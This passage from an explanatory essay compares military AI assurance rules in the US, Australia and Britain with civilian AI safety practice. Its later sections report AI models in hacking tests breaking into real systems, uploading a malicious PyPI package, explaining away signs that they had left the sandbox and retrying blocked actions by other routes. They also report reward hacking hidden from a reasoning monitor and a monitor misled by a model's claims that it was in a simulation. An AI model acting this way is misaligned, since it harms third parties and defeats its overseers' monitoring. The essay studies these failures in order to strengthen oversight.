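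Congress may also write the senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove it by rewriting a directive. A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would do this, and it became the basis for much of the autonomous-weapons text in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027. The bill would also define human judgement more concretely, by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets.

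The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the evidence about long-term use that DARPA's short programs rarely produce, if units report their mistakes. The bill's weak point is its reliance on the operational test office to check that weapons work against a real enemy. Giving that office a new legal duty while cutting its budget by two-thirds would leave it responsible for more judgements than it could support with evidence. The House committee's version was less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 it was unclear whether the Senate text would become law.

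### Australia's method

Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre paid for industry projects and for university research on the ethics and law of autonomous systems. As part of its assurance work, it helped to write a code of practice for autonomous and remotely operated vessels, because a company needs a regulator's permission to put an uncrewed boat in the water.

The centre, the Defence Science and Technology Group and the air force also held a workshop in 2019 that led to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021). The method sorts the issues into five facets: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The trust facet covers topics including safety, supply chains, testing and possible misuse. Most of these concern whether the system deserves trust and what evidence there is for that, so the facet is closer to trustworthiness and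 assurance than to anyone's attitude towards the system.

The method includes a six-item checklist for everyday use. A project team might complete it as follows for the driverless supply vehicle from the previous section if the army now wants to send it through a town.

| Checklist item | Answer for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Describe the military context | It carries supplies between a depot and a camp in an area where attackers ambush convoys |
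| Explain the decisions that the AI supports | It chooses its route and speed and decides when to brake, and it carries no weapon |
| Explain how it works with people and what prevents misuse | A controller at the depot can stop it, and it will not start with passengers aboard |
| Explain the frameworks that apply | Local traffic law, the law of armed conflict and the army's safety rules |
| Employ experts | Army drivers, engineers, lawyers and people who know the town |
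| Verify and validate | Brake tests with a full load, and staged encounters with child-sized dummies |

The first two answers show a problem that the brake tests would have missed. If the vehicle stops for everyone, an attacker can stop it by standing in the road, but if it sometimes keeps going, it may kill a civilian. The checklist does not resolve this, but the method also includes a risk matrix, in which the team records the risk, what it will do about it and who is responsible. The army might decide that the vehicle will always stop and accept that it could lose its cargo. A commander would then be responsible for that decision, which a programmer would otherwise have made by default.

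For projects with more serious risks, the method recommends a fuller plan for legal and ethical assurance. But the method is advice, not official policy, so completing the checklist does not give anyone permission to use a system. A team can also give useless answers, such as "appropriate testing" for the last item. The Nimrod safety case showed how long poor answers can go unnoticed when nobody compares them with the real machine. The official giving permission would need to check the claims in the completed checklist.

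### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). "Dependable" is a good choice of word because it describes the system rather than how people feel about it. JSP 936 covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including software for logistics or office work, whereas the American directive is about weapons. Riskier systems are meant to receive more scrutiny.

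Each main organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation applies the rules. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Project teams must document the system's purpose, the conditions in which it will operate, the data and methods behind it, its ethical risks, how people will work with it and the test results. They must keep this record up to date throughout the system's life.

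For the supply vehicle, these records would let an officer discover that the detector's training pictures all came from fenced military roads. Without the records, the officer might see only that the detector had passed its tests. The records would also help the next officer, who may take over the vehicle years after its designers have left.

Making a named senior officer responsible makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else has checked. But an officer who answers for dozens of AI projects can't examine each one closely, and may approve whatever the project teams submit, like the ship's officer who had ten seconds for each engagement. Britain's experience with safety cases also suggests that the quality of the documents will vary. The ministry could check their quality by having independent engineers repeat some tests in a random sample of projects and compare the results with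 the records.

### Does review cost more than it saves?

The argument for speed is that a weapon cannot protect anyone while it is under review. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that, when Hegseth issued a directive on defences against drones, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also complains of the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology.

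Soldiers' safety is also part of the case for caution. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire. He doubted that a 90-day rewrite left enough time to analyse such risks (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an accident could lead an ally to restrict American use of its bases or airspace, which would give enemies a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident.

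Suppose drone attacks kill two soldiers a month at a base. A new automatic gun would stop the attacks, but testing it would take three months, during which six soldiers would die. Testing would reveal whether the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard. Using the gun immediately would cause an average of 1.2 deaths if the chance of this fault is 10%, and 7.2 if the chance is 60%, so the commander should wait for testing only in the second case.

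Giving permission quickly can be right, but the commander needs some evidence to know whether it is. A few days of testing might be enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 60% one. The commander could also give narrower permission while testing continues, for example to use the gun only when no friendly aircraft are flying nearby. If a weapon is intended for a war that has not started, waiting may weaken deterrence, but it does not lead to deaths each month as it would during a war.

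Senior review under Directive 3000.09 would probably not delay this gun, because a supervised weapon that defends a base against drones is exempt. Counter-drone weapons are therefore a poor argument for weakening the review. Other approval processes may well be too slow, and a November memo from Hegseth was aimed at those, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

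Delays also have other causes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly, and suggested that requiring mature technologies could speed up delivery. A program that starts with technology that does not yet work may spend years fixing it, and skipping the final tests would save only a small part of that time. Strict rules also do not prove that developers follow them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that a congressional watchdog found AI projects did not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely.

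On the public evidence, the case for cutting tests is weaker than the case for cutting paperwork. An official can still make a good decision from a shorter form, but cannot recover a test result that nobody collected. Outsiders cannot judge the case for speeding up the senior review, because the Pentagon does not publish how long reviews take. Without naming any weapons, it could release the number reviewed each year, the typical time for a decision, and the number rejected or sent back for changes.

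## What civilian AI safety could borrow and what it should avoid

Engineers developed most defence assurance methods for machines with one job, such as carrying supplies or steering an aircraft down a runway. Civilian AI safety now largely concerns general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Some defence methods rely on assumptions that don't hold for these systems, but others transfer more easily, and civilian AI safety already uses one of them.

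### Safety cases for advanced AI

In 2024 the British government body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, set out a research program on safety cases. It took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. It noted similar plans by Anthropic, which intended to write "affirmative cases" for highly capable models, and Google DeepMind, which intended to have a red team test its safety cases.

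AISI also acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the time. It planned to write "sketches" instead, guessing at missing details so that other researchers could look for flaws. For existing models, it thought it was enough to make the simpler argument that they lacked the ability to cause certain severe harms.

Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind in 2025. It claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument, as Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe it, has two steps:

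1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by its results on tests designed to measure them.

If the first step is wrong, the test results hardly matter, so the reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The update went out through a privileged channel, and ordinary checks missed the fault even though nobody had hidden it. The reviewers also cited the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012, when faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.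 This is a weaker example because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were accidents, and neither shows that a scheming model would succeed. But the safety case had supported the first step with little more than a short analogy to human employees, and the CrowdStrike failure is a good reason to doubt that analogy.

On the second step, Barrett and colleagues thought the evidence moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If it was research, some of their criticism is too harsh. They did praise the case for being unusually explicit about its weak points.

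Anthropic (2025) based a pilot risk report on similar claims that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals. It also said it was not highly confident that its tests had revealed the models' full abilities.

Some safety engineers think these AI cases leave out much of the method they are named after. In aviation, a safety case starts with the design and lasts until the aircraft retires. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers mostly start a case once a model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that passing tests is only one part of that. For a language model, the equivalent might be evidence of how developers changed its training to limit its knowledge of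 chemical weapons.

This criticism seems right, although evidence about design is weaker for a neural network. An engineer can explain why a wing holds, but developers often can't explain why training produced a particular behaviour, so a record of careful decisions leaves more doubt about the result.

### What the other methods assume

| Defence method | What it assumes | Does this hold for general-purpose models and agents? |
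|---|---|---|
| Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance | Someone knows which outputs were right | Often for computer code, less often for advice or open-ended research |
| Explanations | The stated reasons are the real ones | Not reliably, because models can leave reasons out |
| Reports of competence | Testers can list the conditions of use, and the system notices when they change | Partly, but users keep inventing new tasks |
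| Matching a person's priorities | Someone has tested competence separately | Only in narrow uses, and an agreeable model may share its user's mistakes |
| Meaningful human control | A person has time to understand and intervene | For short tasks, but hardly for an agent that works through the night |
| Formal verification | The network is small, and engineers can define its inputs | No, although proofs can cover ordinary software around the model |
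| Run-time assurance | A computer can check a definition of safety, and a safe backup exists | For limits on files, spending and network access, but not for most harms |
| Assurance cases | The system, its use and its setting are definite | Only if the developer specifies them |
| Official permission | A named person can refuse, and answers for the result | Sometimes, but for a public release that person usually works for the developer |

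Unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent can usually stop partway through a task. It can safely pause while writing a report to ask for help, but stopping halfway through changing a hospital's records could leave them unusable.

### Practices worth borrowing

Civilian AI safety could most easily borrow the habit of saying whose trust is needed and for what. Tate's definition of trustworthiness includes correct use by the intended people. An army can select and train those people, but a public chatbot's users include children and criminals, and no developer can gather evidence that covers all of them equally well. A company could still make a case that its own programmers can safely use an agent to propose code changes that a colleague reviews.

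The nearest civilian practice is the main claim of a safety case, but that claim can leave the system and its use unclear. Google DeepMind's case was for "internal deployment", and Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this meant a few teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that an agent might have. An agent that can edit the software behind Google Search needs much stronger evidence than one that summarises papers.

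Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately would also transfer well. A tester can calculate both for a programmer reviewing an agent's code, just as for an analyst reviewing drone images. The closest civilian work is experiments like the one by Bansal and others, in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. But developers mostly leave such experiments out of the assessments they publish with a new model, which focus much more on what the model does than on what its users accept.

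Better models make over-reliance harder to measure. If an agent is right 99% of the time, reviewers have to look at about 10,000 outputs to encounter 100 mistakes. Testers can plant mistakes instead. Reviewers who know that some mistakes are planted may read more carefully than usual, so testers should probably plant the mistakes in ordinary work.

Civilian AI already has evaluators who are independent of developers, but they often lack access. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing of leading models, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external tests for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. However, the six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on it, and part of that time went to working out possible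 routes to harm and a description of the system, because the published case included neither. DARPA can make outside evaluation a condition of funding, while a civilian evaluator usually needs the developer's agreement.

An outside evaluator can also make mistakes. An outside partner built the hacking exercises from which several of Anthropic's models reached real computers, as described below. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem in AISI's own testing. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

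Civilian developers seem closest to the defence rules on retesting after changes, since they test new models before release. They differ more in what they do between tests. Under Google DeepMind's rules, if a model stays below a warning threshold for a dangerous ability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test will stay below the danger level too. That is reasonable when abilities grow slowly. But Barrett and colleagues point out that safety cases depend on models lacking some of the abilities that developers are actively working to add, because a model with more situational awareness is a more useful product. Barrett and colleagues want each safety case to state what observation would make it invalid.

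A retest also has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose an agent's rate of harmful shortcuts rises from 2% of tasks to 3% in a new version. Testers would need about 3,800 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a few hundred runs, they would probably be unable to distinguish it from chance, even though an agent that does a million tasks a day would take 10,000 more harmful shortcuts each day.

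### An operating envelope that nobody had checked

A stated operating envelope is useful only if the system is inside it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Each test gave a model a fictional story and a target machine, and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a configuration mistake. They were also running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

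In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record, it usually carried on with the attack.

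The test environment failed because it had a hole, and the models failed because they kept going after passing through it. The Defense Science Board wanted machines that would detect and report when they left their operating envelope. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it had left its envelope, but explained it away. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of the model, without the earlier part of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This suggests that the model could recognise the boundary, but that pursuing the task biased its judgement.

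Ordinary engineering can address unintended internet access from the test environment. Testers can try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each test, and Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly gets online. The models' behaviour is harder to fix. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise with no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the software running the simulation is designed to actively provoke bad behaviour. In the harmful runs, the models also treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

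Anthropic's search for the incidents is a warning about record-keeping. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in one of those tests in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### Limits that nobody can write in metres

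Run-time assurance works best when engineers can express safety in quantities that sensors measure. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a railway inspection robot that must maintain a safety distance and keep its battery above a critical level. They also describe a robot that works in a room containing radioactive material and has a separate, formally verified safety program. The regulators at their workshop wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety system were independent.

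Some limits on a language agent are just as definite, such as which addresses it can contact, which files it can change and how much money it can spend. Software outside the model can enforce these limits without having to interpret the model's behaviour. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

But many useful agents need the internet. Uploading a package to PyPI is a normal part of a programmer's work, and whether it does harm depends on what the package contains, who will install it and who gave permission. No formula measures how close an agent is to deceiving someone. Developers therefore use other AI models as filters, which again raises the question of who checks those models.

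Anthropic tested several of these filters on the first three incidents after the fact. The filter in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic thinks this would have stopped both attacks. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because that attack looked so much like a permitted exercise. Stricter filters designed to stop hacking would have caught all three attacks, but Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests because they go off too often. False alarms matter in defence systems too, and F-16 pilots trusted Auto GCAS for its lack of them.

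The controlled system can also look for a way around a block. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route after being blocked. Anthropic thinks the filter would have stopped most of these attempts because they were simple. A more capable model might make attempts that are harder to stop.

### Systems that respond to the test

Defence engineers usually treat a component as something that might fail, and they worry a great deal about enemies outside the machine. They have had little reason to ask whether a component might recognise a test, or find a way to score well without doing the job.

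A system's ability to recognise tests affects even the simplest calculation in testing. The supply vehicle's 3,000 staged encounters supported a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 because a pedestrian detector works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Suppose a language model passes 3,000 tests, but recognises nine out of ten of them and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the testers don't know which 300 they are. Those 300 passes support a limit of only about 1 failure in 100.

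A model's written reasoning seems to offer a way round this, because many models work through a problem in words before they act, and people or software can read those words. But training can easily spoil this evidence, as Google found out by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good grade without properly doing the task.

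Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A reader who looked only at the model's reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

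This was one small training run, and it did not produce a released model. However, in a comparable Google run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Developers who want to use a warning sign to monitor a model should not grade the model on it. In a simpler case of training interfering with a safeguard, some of Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents came to depend on their safety filter.

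Even reasoning that nobody has penalised can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had the opposite effect in the internal research model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Developers would therefore benefit from running the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigating when the results disagree.

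Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July 2026 the company said the incidents seemed closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it acknowledged that it had drawn too firm a conclusion from the models' statements.

### Mistakes not to repeat

Several defence programs wanted people to trust machines so that people would use them, and civilian developers have the same incentive. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, and was rewarded only if it accepted failure instead of trying to get round the obstacle. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second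 version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic had some reason to remove the practice tasks, including weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It now calls the removal a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. In a later experiment, a version with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Employees' preferences were a poor guide to the model's safety, much as trust ratings were a poor guide to which of RoboLeader's messages helped people most.

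The second danger is paper assurance, as the Nimrod safety case showed when 14 people died. Feakins and colleagues found an AI safety case template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. Such an argument would need to establish that a model that failed a set of hacking tests would also fail when a skilled criminal gives it better tools. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more fundamentally that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that in established industries a safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

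That reply is persuasive only if the case covers how the developer works as well as the finished product. Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model cannot justify deploying it in high-risk settings without evidence about the organisation that made it. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5, for example, did not reveal how serious the problem was, but a reviewer who knew that the company had removed the practice tasks could have asked for more tests of the behaviour those tasks were meant to teach.

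The last mistake is to call a system trusted when nobody has measured trust in it. The public reports on Air Combat Evolution's dogfights did not include that measurement, and a company that calls its assistant trusted because millions of people use it has even less evidence. To support the claim, the company would have to specify which users it means and for which tasks, and measure how often those users accept the assistant's wrong answers.

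### Whether defence is a suitable model

A critic might reasonably object to learning from the military at all. The sponsors of these programs wanted machines that would help win wars, and the civilians those machines might harm had no say in the requirements. Commanders can order soldiers to use a system, while patients and customers can often refuse. Because of secrecy, the published results may also be the flattering ones.

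The sponsors' aims can also affect the method. DARPA's triage researchers measured whether medics would delegate to a system that shared their priorities, a natural question for an agency that wants delegation. A hospital would care more about whether patients did better.

There is also a technical objection. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu et al., 2020), the report of a workshop series funded by the US National Science Foundation, concluded that autonomous systems need a major rethink of assurance and that adapting existing practices would not be enough. The case for a rethink is stronger now that agents can spend 30 hours attacking a network.

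The usual reply is that people can judge a method separately from its sponsor. Researchers can calculate over-reliance as the same fraction whether the machine is looking for tanks or tumours. A control barrier function keeps a robot inside its safe set if the equations describe the robot correctly, regardless of who funded the mathematics. Safety cases originally came from the nuclear industry.

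This reply works better for methods than for results. A hospital can check the arithmetic of over-reliance for itself, but not an air force's claim that a system performed well in tests whose records are secret. The hospital should give such claims little weight, particularly if they come from the organisation that wants to use the system. Even with a sound method, civilian users have to choose their own measure of success.

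Civilian AI companies also keep secrets, for commercial and security reasons. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer who withholds evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. Anthropic has gone further in one case by publishing the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can compare the company's account with what the model did. It has also agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.
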